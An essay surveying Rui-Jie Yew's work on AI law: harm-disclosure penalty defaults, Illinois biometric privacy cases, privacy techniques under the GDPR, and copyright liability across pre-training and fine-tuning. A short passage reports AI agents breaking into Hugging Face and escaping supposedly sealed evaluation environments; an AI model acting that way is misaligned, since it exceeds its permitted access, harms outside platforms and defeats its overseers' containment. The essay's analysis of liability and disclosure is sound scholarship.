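# Rui-Jie Yew on AI law: harm disclosure, privacy, copyright and the EU AI Act

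## Rui-Jie Yew's career and her 2022 proposal on disclosing AI harms

Rui-Jie Yew is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies how law changes the technology that companies build. She asks what a company will make in response to a rule if it wants to spend as little as possible on compliance. She has examined this question for rules on biometric data, privacy, copyright and the EU's AI Act, in papers most of which have co-authors. Her work relies mainly on legal texts and on how AI systems work, and includes little measurement.

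Yew took a joint degree in computer science and mathematics at Scripps and Harvey Mudd colleges in California. Her CV lists an engineering internship on Google's anonymization team in 2020 and a research internship at Sony AI in 2021 under Alice Xiang, who later co-authored a study of the Illinois biometric privacy law with her. From 2021 to 2023 she did a master's at MIT in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group, and in 2022 she interned at NIST, the US standards institute. She moved to Brown in 2023 for a doctorate under Suresh Venkatasubramanian. In November 2026 CNTR, Brown's center for technological responsibility, still listed her as a PhD student.

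Yew told MIT's Technology and Policy Program, where she took her master's, that an internship in privacy had made her curious about the policy behind the code. She hoped her research would draw attention to "the unexpected ways in which regulation is already shaping technology development". By November 2024, in the second year of her doctorate, she emphasized companies' motives more. Stuart-Cunningham (2024), in *Brown CS And CNTR PhD Student Rui-Jie Yew And Collaborators*, quotes her on the gaps between technology and law, and on "how companies can harness these tensions to secure their own competitive advantages". She said there that anyone looking at a law should ask, "What is the least-cost path of compliance?"

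Much of her work concerns when in the AI lifecycle a rule applies. The lifecycle runs from collecting data through pre-training, fine-tuning and deployment to use. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a company trains a general model on a broad dataset before anyone has decided on a particular use for it. Fine-tuning trains that model further for a narrower task, usually on a smaller dataset. It often changes much more than the last layer of the network, sometimes every weight in the model, although simplified accounts describe it as retraining only that layer.

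The other term is avoision, which Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) borrow from earlier legal scholarship in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. It means conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a behavior as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. In one of their examples, when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

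The 2022 paper on disclosing harms came before that one, but it seems to address a related problem. If the law treats a company harshly for harms it knows about, the company can protect itself by deliberately not finding out about them.

### The study that becomes evidence

Suppose a company's engineers write a memo estimating that a new model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a large loss. If the loss happens, lawyers for the people harmed will want that memo because it is unusually valuable under American negligence law. Under the Hand formula, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a defendant breaches its duty of care (the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others) if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Plaintiffs usually have to guess at those numbers, but *Operational Agency* (2026) points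 out that they can find them in internal risk assessments, which they can demand as evidence in a lawsuit.

A company that never ran the study has no memo to hand over, but that doesn't protect it completely. *Operational Agency* also argues that a failure to do rigorous adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, would itself be strong evidence of a breach. A court can ask why a company didn't test for a familiar weakness such as jailbreaking, where users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Ignorance therefore protects a company best when nobody has described the kind of harm before, because it is hard to say which test was missing. Unfortunately, outsiders most need the company's research on those same harms.

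### Penalty defaults

Contract law addressed a similar problem in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. The crankshaft of a mill's steam engine broke, and the owners sent it by carrier to serve as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle, and the owners sued for their lost profits. The court held that the carrier did not owe those profits because it had no way of knowing that the mill could not run without the shaft. Under the resulting rule, a party that breaks a contract owes only for the losses it could have foreseen from what it knew.

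In 1989 the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner reinterpreted this rule in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. A default rule is the term that the law supplies when a contract is silent. Ayres and Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party will dislike, rather than the one most parties would have agreed to, so that the better-informed party reveals what it knows to avoid that term. They called this a penalty default. The miller knows what a late delivery would cost him and the carrier does not. The miller forfeits his lost profits unless he tells the carrier, who can then charge more and take more care.

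Even in contract law, this rule isn't always better than broader liability. Bebchuk and Shavell (1991), in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, found conditions under which each does better. One factor is the effort of communicating, since it takes less effort to have a few unusual customers speak up than to have all the ordinary ones sign a disclaimer.

Yew and her MIT adviser, Hadfield-Menell, applied the idea to AI in *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (2022). They looked for ways to give companies a reason "to research and disclose potential harms that their AI systems might cause", as Yew told MIT TPP.

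The "research" in that description was unnecessary in *Hadley*, where the miller already knew that his mill was idle and could have told the carrier in a sentence. An AI company often has to pay to find out about a risk, so the penalty for silence has to be large enough to outweigh the cost of investigating as well as the awkwardness of disclosing. The silent party in *Hadley* was the victim, who lost part of his claim, whereas with AI the party that knows more is usually the one causing the harm, and the natural penalty is heavier liability. The people harmed may also be strangers with no contract with the company, who could not have bargained over the risk even if they had been told about it.

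Companies can even hold the information without knowing it. Anthropic went back over its own evaluation runs only after another company's accident in 2026, in which AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Anthropic found and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed. The test environments were supposed to be sealed but were not.

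### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and so are the two legal rules. They illustrate the theory and are not Yew and Hadfield-Menell's own scheme.

A company is about to release a system with a hidden flaw. The flaw has a 10% chance of causing $50m of harm, or $5m on average. A study costing $1m would find it, and the company could then remove it for $2m. Finding and fixing the flaw costs $3m in total, so society is $2m better off on average if the company does both. Whether the company will do so depends on the rule it faces.

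| What the company does | Expected cost if the law excuses unknown harms | Expected cost under full liability for undisclosed harms |
|---|---|---|
| No study | $0 | $5m |
| Study, disclose and fix | $3m | $3m |
| Study, stay silent, leave the flaw | $6m | $6m |

If the law excuses unknown harms, the company's cheapest option is not to look for them, and the potential victims bear the whole $5m risk. If the company is fully liable for undisclosed harms, it looks for them, because not looking would cost it $2m more.

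The table omits a problematic option, in which the company does the study, discloses the flaw, and releases the system without fixing it. If disclosure alone removed its liability, this would cost $1m, less than any other option under the second rule, and the harm would be as likely as before. Companies should therefore keep some liability for harms they disclose and could have prevented. Ordinary negligence would be enough here, because the fix costs $2m and the expected harm is $5m, so a company that skips the fix is in breach under the Hand formula. This is one good reason to want mitigation as well as disclosure, both of which appear in the title of the 2022 paper.

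Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, would give the same $5m and $3m. The company would find and fix the flaw without telling anyone, so disclosure adds nothing in this example. It becomes valuable when the company can't fix the flaw alone, or when customers, regulators or other developers with the same flaw could act on the information.

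### Where the incentive fails

Companies can most easily get around a rule that rewards disclosure by disclosing everything in vague terms. Vague disclosure already occurs under US securities rules, which require public companies to describe their material risks in their annual reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares corporate disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, analyzes the report that Microsoft filed in August 2018. Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that its datasets might contain biased information. It also said that issues involving human rights, privacy and employment might damage its brand and results. These statements were true but too general to help someone at risk from a particular Microsoft product.

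Those reports are for investors, so it would be unfair to blame Microsoft for not writing to the public. But if a paragraph like that gave a company relief from liability, every company would file one. *Hadley* discourages this because a miller who exaggerates his losses pays the carrier more. A disclosure rule for AI would need a similar deterrent, such as giving relief only for harms that the company describes specifically enough for an outsider to test.

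California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires more than a general warning. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, release summaries of their risk assessments with new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act is a plain mandate rather than a penalty default. Complying doesn't protect a company from other lawsuits, and a company that doesn't disclose faces a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That is less than the $3m it costs to find and fix the flaw in the example. The act probably wouldn't cover that flaw anyway, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, from a single incident.

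Heavier liability also works only if someone can prove where the harm came from. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the case that AI makes this difficult, because complex systems can obscure what caused what and ordinary people's lack of expertise makes lawsuits more expensive. In the example, if the chance of tracing the harm to the company drops below 60%, its expected bill for not looking drops below $3m, and ignorance is the cheaper choice again. If a hiring system wrongly rejects a few applicants at each of a thousand employers, the chance could easily be below 60%, since no applicant sees the pattern.

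The threat of a penalty can also fail when a company has little money. A company with $20m can lose at most $20m, so a 10% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $2m, which is less than the $3m prevention would cost. The company would need more than $30m for the threat to work. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil argues more broadly that even if AI companies compensated everyone they feasibly could, they would still pay far less than the risks they create. He proposes strict liability, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and compulsory liability insurance. Insurance would also help a penalty default, because an insurer that may have to pay has a reason to ask what the company has checked.

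### Liability or inspection

People who work on AI liability disagree about whether it encourages companies to look for harms or discourages them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents the optimistic view that liability creates a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that the threat of lawsuits will discourage the leading developers from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks, even though society depends on those developers to discover them. Much of his article defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits, but he calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and he thinks no change to the liability rules could adequately fix this.

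His claim seems too strong as a general one. It implies that a penalty default can't be enough either, since it is a change to the liability rules. But the second rule in the example is such a change, and under it the company is better off looking for harm. That is true only because a court can trace the harm back to the company, which is a lot to assume with a new kind of risk, since the company's own study may be the only evidence that could connect the two. A penalty default therefore looks most promising for harms that people already know how to recognize, and least promising for the ones that worry Ramakrishnan.

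Another option, described in ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), is to offer companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and transparency. Companies would then no longer have to fear an incriminating memo. But unless the auditors could insist on a fix, a company facing the $1m choice from the example could report the flaw and leave it unfixed.

In an earlier article, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil has defended liability against this view, arguing that it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers do not bear the risks they impose on others. He has a point about who should pay, but making a company pay for a harm does not ensure that anyone finds it in time. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power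 to ensure that developers investigate their risks properly. In the example, such a body or expert could order the $1m study whether or not the company wanted to know the answer.

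## Facial data and data protection law: the papers of 2022 and 2024

Yew's other 2022 paper is about how American courts apply the Illinois biometric privacy law, BIPA, to software that processes faces. She wrote it with Alice Xiang of Sony AI, drawing mostly on court rulings and complaints. In its account, a company can protect itself by choosing which data to handle and on whose device, whereas in the disclosure paper it could do so by not learning about a harm.

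Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It must publish a schedule for deleting the data, and it may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. The act excludes photographs, and it doesn't apply to state or local government agencies. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

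In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed those sums to multiply by treating every scan as a new violation, so a worker who scanned a finger 500 times could in theory claim $500,000. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes how a 2024 amendment overturned that ruling and limited each person to one recovery. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the amendment to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The amendment reduced potential damages but did not change which data the act covers. A company that scanned the faces of 10,000 Illinois residents without consent could still owe $10m.

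Yew and Xiang (2022), in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, distinguish two kinds of face data that courts had treated alike. A face template is a numerical representation of a person's face that software can compute from many angles and use to recognize that person again. Facial landmarks are points that mark the positions of features such as the eyes and lips, and some systems use five while others use more than 90. Landmarks usually identify people less well than templates, but software can still use them to guess someone's emotions.

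Most companies settled before a court had to rule on such details. Facebook paid $650m and TikTok $92m. Others kept products out of Illinois. Google turned off a selfie feature there, and Sony, Xiang's employer, didn't sell its Aibo robot dog there. Yew and Xiang contrast this with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exempts anonymous data and so gives companies a reason to invest in anonymization. They found four points on which engineers and courts seemed to want different things from privacy.

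### Templates that stay on the phone

Apple's Photos app groups pictures of the same person without the data leaving the user's device, a design that engineers tend to consider more private. In *Hazlitt v. Apple*, the company argued that it did not possess face templates it never received. A federal trial court refused to dismiss the claim in 2021. Users couldn't turn the grouping off or remove the album it produced, and the court thought this much control by Apple could amount to possession. Yew and Xiang took this as a sign that courts cared about the user's control as well as the data's location.

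They also say that the law recognizes battery use from on-device processing as a harm. Their evidence is weak because it comes from the plaintiffs' complaint in the TikTok case, which settled.

Later rulings have gone against them on control. In *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022), the Appellate Court of Illinois ruled for Apple over Touch ID and Face ID because the data stayed on the device and users chose to turn the features on. That choice made the ruling compatible with *Hazlitt*. But in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (August 7, 2026), the plaintiffs alleged that they could not disable face grouping in Samsung's photo app, and the Seventh Circuit still ruled against them. It held that a BIPA claim requires that the company control the data, not just the software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates.

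The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and the Illinois court could still disagree. The Seventh Circuit's reading fits the words "possess" and "collect" better than *Hazlitt* did, but it has an odd consequence. Under *Barnett*, the user captures the data, and in a photo app the user captures the faces of friends and passersby. BIPA's definition of a "private entity" includes any individual. Taken literally, this means the phone's owner might need written consent from everyone in the pictures, while the company that designed the scanning needs none.

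Within weeks, a Washington Legal Foundation commentary by four lawyers at the corporate law firm Mayer Brown, WLF (2026), recommended designs that create and store biometric data only on the user's device, with no way for the company to access, modify or use it. This is a good example of the least-cost compliance that Yew studies, and it isn't obviously bad. If Samsung really can't reach the templates, nobody can steal them from Samsung. But such designs give no say to users who never wanted their friends' faces scanned.

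### A million faces from Flickr

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of one million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr with measurements of the faces in them. IBM's researchers wanted to help others fix face recognition systems that worked badly on women and people with darker skin. Two Illinois residents whose photos were in the set sued IBM, and then sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining it. The companies argued that they did not need consent from the people in the pictures because they had no relationship with them. The courts rejected this argument and let the consent claims proceed.

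Yew and Xiang point out that this fits badly with normal practice in computer vision, where many researchers regard public or openly licensed images as free to use. A license doesn't solve the problem, because the photographer grants it and may not know the people in the picture. One of the plaintiffs had photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago.

Microsoft and Amazon won their cases in October 2022 because the court found too little connection to Illinois, not because of a ruling on consent, as Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits* reports. A company that trains its models elsewhere may therefore have a defense that doesn't depend on how it got the images of faces.

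Yew and Xiang also use these cases to criticize how courts have applied BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data. The courts asked whether a product gives customers access to the data. A searchable database of mugshots does, and the court let that claim go ahead. The claim against Microsoft failed because the plaintiffs said only that their faces had improved its technology. Yew and Xiang think this test overlooks the value of data in training, since a face recognition system couldn't work without training faces, even if customers never see them. They also think that companies passing around a dataset looks a lot like the market in biometric data that the ban was meant to prevent.

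The argument is reasonable, but Microsoft turned out to be a poor example. The 2022 order in *Vance v. Microsoft*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes two downloads, one by a contractor and one by a research intern. The contractor tested some of the images and found their quality too low. The intern spent about half an hour looking at the set and found that it lacked several photos of the same person. Neither was interested in IBM's face measurements. Amazon also decided against using the set, according to Willkie (2022). The legal gap is also narrower than it sounds, because BIPA requires consent when a company obtains the data, whatever it does with the data afterwards.

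A better test is now in the courts. Capitol News Illinois reported that in May 2026 a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions over the use of their voices to train AI. The defendants include Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The complaint against Nvidia, described in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026), alleges that the company took voiceprints from public recordings and commercially distributed models built on them. If the plaintiffs prove this, a court will have to consider how much of a person's voiceprint remains in a model trained on it.

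### When does a scan identify someone?

The researchers who blurred the faces in ImageNet, a large image dataset, first found them with an Amazon tool that looks for the eyes, nose and mouth. Yew and Xiang noticed that if those points count as a scan of face geometry, blurring people's faces to protect their privacy could violate BIPA. Publishing the unblurred photos would not, because the act excludes photographs.

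They wrote that courts had not seriously considered whether a scan can identify anyone. This was a slight overstatement even in 2022, since an earlier ruling in *Hazlitt* had said that the data must be capable of identifying a person. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit decided the case on this question. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. For each face in a photo, Facebook computed a string of numbers called a face signature, compared it with the stored templates of the uploader's friends, and then deleted it. The court said that BIPA protects non-users as well as users, but Zellmer lost because the court found that a face signature could not identify him.

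The court relied heavily on testimony that nobody can reconstruct a face from the numbers. This seems like the wrong test, because face recognition compares numbers and doesn't need to reconstruct the face. The same kind of signature could have identified Zellmer if Facebook had had a template of his face to compare it with. Whether data identifies someone therefore depends partly on what other data the company holds.

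Under *Zellmer*, facial landmarks used only to place a blur probably fall outside BIPA, but courts in Illinois have not settled the matter. The trial judge in the Samsung case ruled that the app could recognize faces but not identify individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024), and the Seventh Circuit avoided the question on appeal. The Seventh Circuit has also let a class action over Amazon's virtual try-on feature proceed, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*.

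The fourth disagreement is over purpose. BIPA gives a face scan the same protection whether a company uses it for a cartoon filter or to track people through a shop. The TikTok settlement covered face filters as well as software that guessed users' demographics, and Yew and Xiang think the guessing was the more serious intrusion. They want the law to account for such differences, but this conflicts with their wish to protect people whose faces go into training data. A company may not know what it will build when it collects a dataset, and IBM's stated purpose was fairness, but a rule that ignores purpose can at least apply at that stage.

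### The 2024 paper

In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) extend the argument from faces to personal data in general. They assume that the mathematics behind privacy techniques works as promised, and argue that using these techniques can take data outside the scope of the law and so allow companies to combine and exploit more of it. They connect this to avoision. Lucy Qin, of Georgetown University, has built cryptographic systems of the kind they discuss, and Yew has written code for privacy libraries.

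The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Anonymous data is exempt. Pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names, is harder to classify because somebody usually keeps the key. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the agency could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about the recipient when it collected their comments. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, which defines personal data in the same way as the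 GDPR.

This ruling supports part of the 2024 paper's argument. A company that receives well-disguised data may have no duties under the GDPR, although the company that disguised it still has them.

### Matching two lists in secret

Private set intersection lets two companies find out which people are on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose an ad platform knows who saw an advertisement for running shoes, and a card company knows who bought some. (The people and amounts are invented.)

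| Person | Ad platform's record | Card company's record |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | saw the ad | no purchase |
| Ben | saw the ad | spent $80 |
| Chloe | saw the ad | no purchase |
| Dev | saw the ad | spent $120 |
| Eli | did not see the ad | spent $60 |

In one common method, each company turns every customer's email address into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power, *a* for the platform and *b* for the card company. They swap lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Since (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, Ben's address becomes the same number on both lists. Neither company can work backwards to an address it didn't already have, because they do the arithmetic in a system where undoing a power is infeasible.

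The platform can see that Ben and Dev matched if the card company returns the platform's list in its original order, but learns only that two people matched if the card company shuffles the list first. With some extra encryption, the companies can also add up the spending, so the result is "two buyers, $200" with no names.

Yew and colleagues' main example is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard reportedly sold Google customer data so that Google could see whether its ads led to purchases in shops. Google said its encryption prevented both sides from seeing each other's personally identifiable information. Yew and colleagues warn that such matching can show what a person buys, when, and for how much. This is true if the output links individual records, but a total would show the platform only that its ad worked, and nothing definite about any individual customer. Google's cryptographers have published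 a protocol for measuring ads that outputs only a total. The paper doesn't establish whether Google and Mastercard used that kind, so its claim about more detailed individual tracking is unproven for this deal.

Totals aren't always safe either. If the platform runs the match again without Ben, the answer is one buyer and $120, so Ben must have spent $80. Companies can prevent this by limiting repeated queries or adding random noise.

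The third possibility, which fits the paper's argument best, is that the companies use the matched records to train a model together without either seeing the other's columns. The finished model can predict what Ben will buy even though nobody can read his purchases.

The paper quotes a finding that most such projects so far have used "data that is not subject to privacy protection under the law". That data may have had no legal protection to begin with, rather than losing it because of the cryptography. In the EU, both companies in the example would be processing personal data when they prepared their own lists, and would need a legal basis to do so.

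### Training on data that nobody collects

Federated learning trains a model without gathering the data in one place. The company sends a copy of the model to each phone, the phone adjusts it using the owner's data, and the company receives only the adjustments, which it averages into a new shared model. Yew and colleagues worry that the company can then deny that it processed anyone's data. They draw on the legal scholar Michael Veale, who has suggested that phone owners might even count as "controllers", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how data is processed.

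In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organization can be a controller of data it never sees. So a company that designs the training and decides its purpose would have trouble shifting responsibility to the phone owners.

After the Samsung case, BIPA looks weaker against federated training on faces, though a court could rule either way. A company could train a face recognition system on templates that stay on users' phones and argue that it never controlled them. But it would be using the templates, and the court stressed that nobody had alleged Samsung could use its users' templates. The Mayer Brown lawyers' advice likewise assumes that the company can't use the data.

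Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. A customer can encrypt 3 and 5, send them to a server, and get back an encrypted 8 that only the customer can read. If an AI developer encrypts its dataset and rents a cloud company's computers to train on it, the cloud company never sees the data. Yew and colleagues suggest that people might then conclude that no one handled the data. This is the paper's least convincing step, because the developer had the readable data before encrypting it and remains responsible for it.

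Their evidence that companies do shift responsibility comes from a case that involved no special cryptography. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that Microsoft had called itself a "processor" of schoolchildren's data and the schools the controllers, although Microsoft set the terms and the schools had little ability to audit it. The label did not fully protect Microsoft. In October 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled against the company in one of the complaints, over a pupil's right to see their own data. Duties can move between roles in a similar way under the EU AI Act.

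### People who aren't in the data

The broadest argument in the paper concerns people whose data was never used. Differential privacy, the technique of adding carefully measured noise, promises that including any one person makes little difference to the result. Formally, if datasets *D* and *D′* differ by one person's record, then for every set *S* of possible results of the computation *M*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

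With ε = 0.1, adding or removing Ben's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. But the formula doesn't limit what the company can learn about people similar to him, and learning about such people is usually why it wants the data. One study that Yew and colleagues cite found that a language model could infer that a writer lived in Melbourne from a mention of a "hook turn", a local driving maneuver. Removing the writer's own records from the training data wouldn't have prevented this inference.

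This is a strong objection to laws that protect people only through their own data. But it also applies to almost all statistics, including medical research that helps people who were not in the study. So the objection has to be to particular uses, and the paper's remedies mostly follow from that.

Yew and colleagues accept some uses of secure computation. In Boston, employers have used it to measure pay gaps by race and gender without revealing their payrolls to each other, and 54 museums took part in a similar study of workplace culture. The participants contributed data for a stated purpose and knew in advance exactly what the researchers would calculate.

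Their first remedy is to build such limits into the software. A system could refuse any calculation that its contributors had not approved, or make data unusable after a certain date or number of uses. In the shoe example, it could allow one total for the whole list and reject the second query, which exposed Ben. This is practical where several parties must agree on the calculation anyway, but a company working alone with its own data could approve every calculation.

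Yew and colleagues would also let companies use exemptions for anonymized data only if they accept a duty to "system subjects", the people on whom a system is used, whether or not their data helped to build it. The duty would draw on the loyalty and care that professionals owe their clients. It addresses the Melbourne problem directly because it depends on whom the system affects rather than where its data came from. But the paper doesn't say what a company must do when its system helps some of these people and hurts others, as a system that sets insurance prices would. Regulators would also need detailed information about how systems treat people. Yew and colleagues suggest collecting it with differential privacy, and they cite a proposal to demand stronger proof from companies that withhold data from regulators on privacy grounds.

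The last remedy adapts the doctrine of equivalents from patent law, under which someone who changes a detail of a patented invention still infringes if the new version does the same thing in the same way with the same result. Yew and colleagues propose a similar test for privacy techniques, based on whether the design gives individuals meaningful protection, considering what the system is ultimately for. A court couldn't copy the patent test directly, because private set intersection reaches its result in a very different way from handing over a customer list, so it would have to give more weight to the result. On that basis, a protocol that reveals only "two buyers, $200" should pass, and one that adds Ben's purchases to his advertising profile should not, however good the encryption is.

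## Copyright when different companies pre-train and fine-tune a model, 2023–2025

A test based on a system's ultimate purpose works only once someone has decided that purpose. Copyright scholars had proposed a similar test for AI training, and two of Yew's other papers explain why it is difficult to apply when one company trains a model and another chooses its use. *Break It Till You Make It* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a short workshop paper, sets out the problem. *Break It 'Til You Make It* (Yew, 2024) develops it further, using lawsuits over older technologies to predict how AI companies might limit their liability.

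Under American law, copying a work without permission is legal if it counts as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. Yew and Hadfield-Menell examine proposals to judge the purpose of training largely by what the finished system does. Training a system to sort songs by genre would probably be lawful, because the system only learns facts about the songs, but training one to write songs might not be, because it might exploit the musicians' own expression.

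Yew and Hadfield-Menell cite a pre-trained music model that developers can adapt to classify genres or to complete melodies. A company that copies songs to pre-train such a model may not know which it will later do, and a different company may decide its use.

### The Ariana Grande example

In the paper's main example, Company A pre-trains a model on a large set of recordings that includes Ariana Grande's catalogue. The model turns songs into lists of numbers. Company B adds a layer that produces music and fine-tunes it on a few public-domain melodies, labeled as good or bad completions. The product then generates a melody very similar to Grande's "Thank U, Next", which goes viral.

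Yew and Hadfield-Menell think a court could quite plausibly find infringement if one company had done all of this. When two companies split the work, each seems to have a defense. Company A can say that it only analyzed the building blocks of music. Company B can say that it used no copyrighted material, and perhaps none of its employees has ever listened to Grande. Pre-training, the only stage that used her songs, is then the easiest to defend.

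Company B's defense is weaker than it looks, because copyright infringement doesn't require intent. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had infringed another song in "My Sweet Lord" by copying it subconsciously. Copying from a copy also counts as copying, so it doesn't help Company B that the melody came from another company's model. Company B could argue coincidence, but a near copy of a hit that was in the training data is unlikely to arise by chance.

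Company A's story is also technically doubtful, because Company B's layer couldn't have learned "Thank U, Next" from a few public-domain tunes. Unless a user typed in most of the melody, the song probably came from Company A's model, which must have stored more than building blocks. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that a court could treat such a model as itself an infringing copy. Company A would then be directly liable for releasing it, and Company B might be liable for downloading it.

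Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images it learned from. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the American case that Yew and Hadfield-Menell mention at the start of their paper, a judge in 2024 refused to dismiss artists' copyright claims against the art website DeviantArt, even though it had built its product on another company's model, Stable Diffusion.

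Company A also had to copy Grande's recordings into a training set before it could train a model. That copying is reproduction, which normally needs permission. Splitting the work between two companies doesn't change this, so Company A's position depends on fair use.

### From Betamax to Grokster

Company A might be liable for what Company B does even if its own copying is lawful. Secondary liability covers those who help, induce or profit from someone else's infringement. Companies that made copying technology spent decades designing it to avoid this liability.

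Contributory liability traditionally applied to someone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Film studios tried to use it against Sony, whose Betamax recorders let people tape television programs. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the Court's holding that selling copying equipment is lawful if the equipment is "merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

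Vicarious liability applies to someone who has the right and ability to control an infringement and a direct financial interest in it, even if they don't know about it. On Napster, a file-sharing service, the songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2001 that Napster was probably liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement, because it knew of infringing files, could block the people sharing them, and benefited as its audience grew.

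The next companies, Grokster and StreamCast, got rid of the central index. Their software searched other users' computers directly, so the companies couldn't see or stop particular transfers, and the lower courts ruled in their favor. Another service, Aimster, encrypted its users' exchanges so that it couldn't tell what they were copying, but in 2003 the Seventh Circuit treated this deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

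The Supreme Court ruled against Grokster and StreamCast in 2005 on a third ground, inducement, which covers anyone who distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement. They had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as people shared more. The Court added that failing to filter would not have made them liable by itself.

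File-sharing systems then divided up the work further. The makers of BitTorrent software supplied a way to move files, and separate websites helped people find them. In 2009 one of those sites, The Pirate Bay, shut down the server that connected its users, leaving their computers to find each other. Despite such changes, courts still held some site operators liable for encouraging infringement.

An AI company could do something similar by releasing a general model and then having no contact with its users. Anderson, in an article on secondary liability, argues that the *Sony* rule may protect model developers only if they have no ongoing relationship with users. This gives developers a bad incentive to avoid contact with users, when staying in touch would let them fix the model. A company that hosts a model and charges for it looks more like Napster. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative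 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that such a company can probably add guardrails against infringing outputs and is paid by its users, which together may be enough for vicarious liability.

The analogy doesn't hold for training data, because Company A needs to copy songs to build its product, while Grokster could distribute its software without copying any. Yew and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difference. It matters a lot because copyright owners can sue Company A for its own copying without first proving that someone else infringed. A split between companies also doesn't show that anyone is practicing avoision. Pre-training is expensive, which is enough to explain why a few rich companies do it and many smaller ones fine-tune.

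### Fair use in court

In July 2026, Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) reported that no US court, not even a trial court, had issued a final decision on liability in this area. The rulings so far are partial, but they test the papers' predictions.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download and fine-tune. He found the training highly transformative, partly because Llama could do many different things. This was consistent with Yew and Hadfield-Menell's earlier argument that the lack of a fixed use would make pre-training easier to defend.

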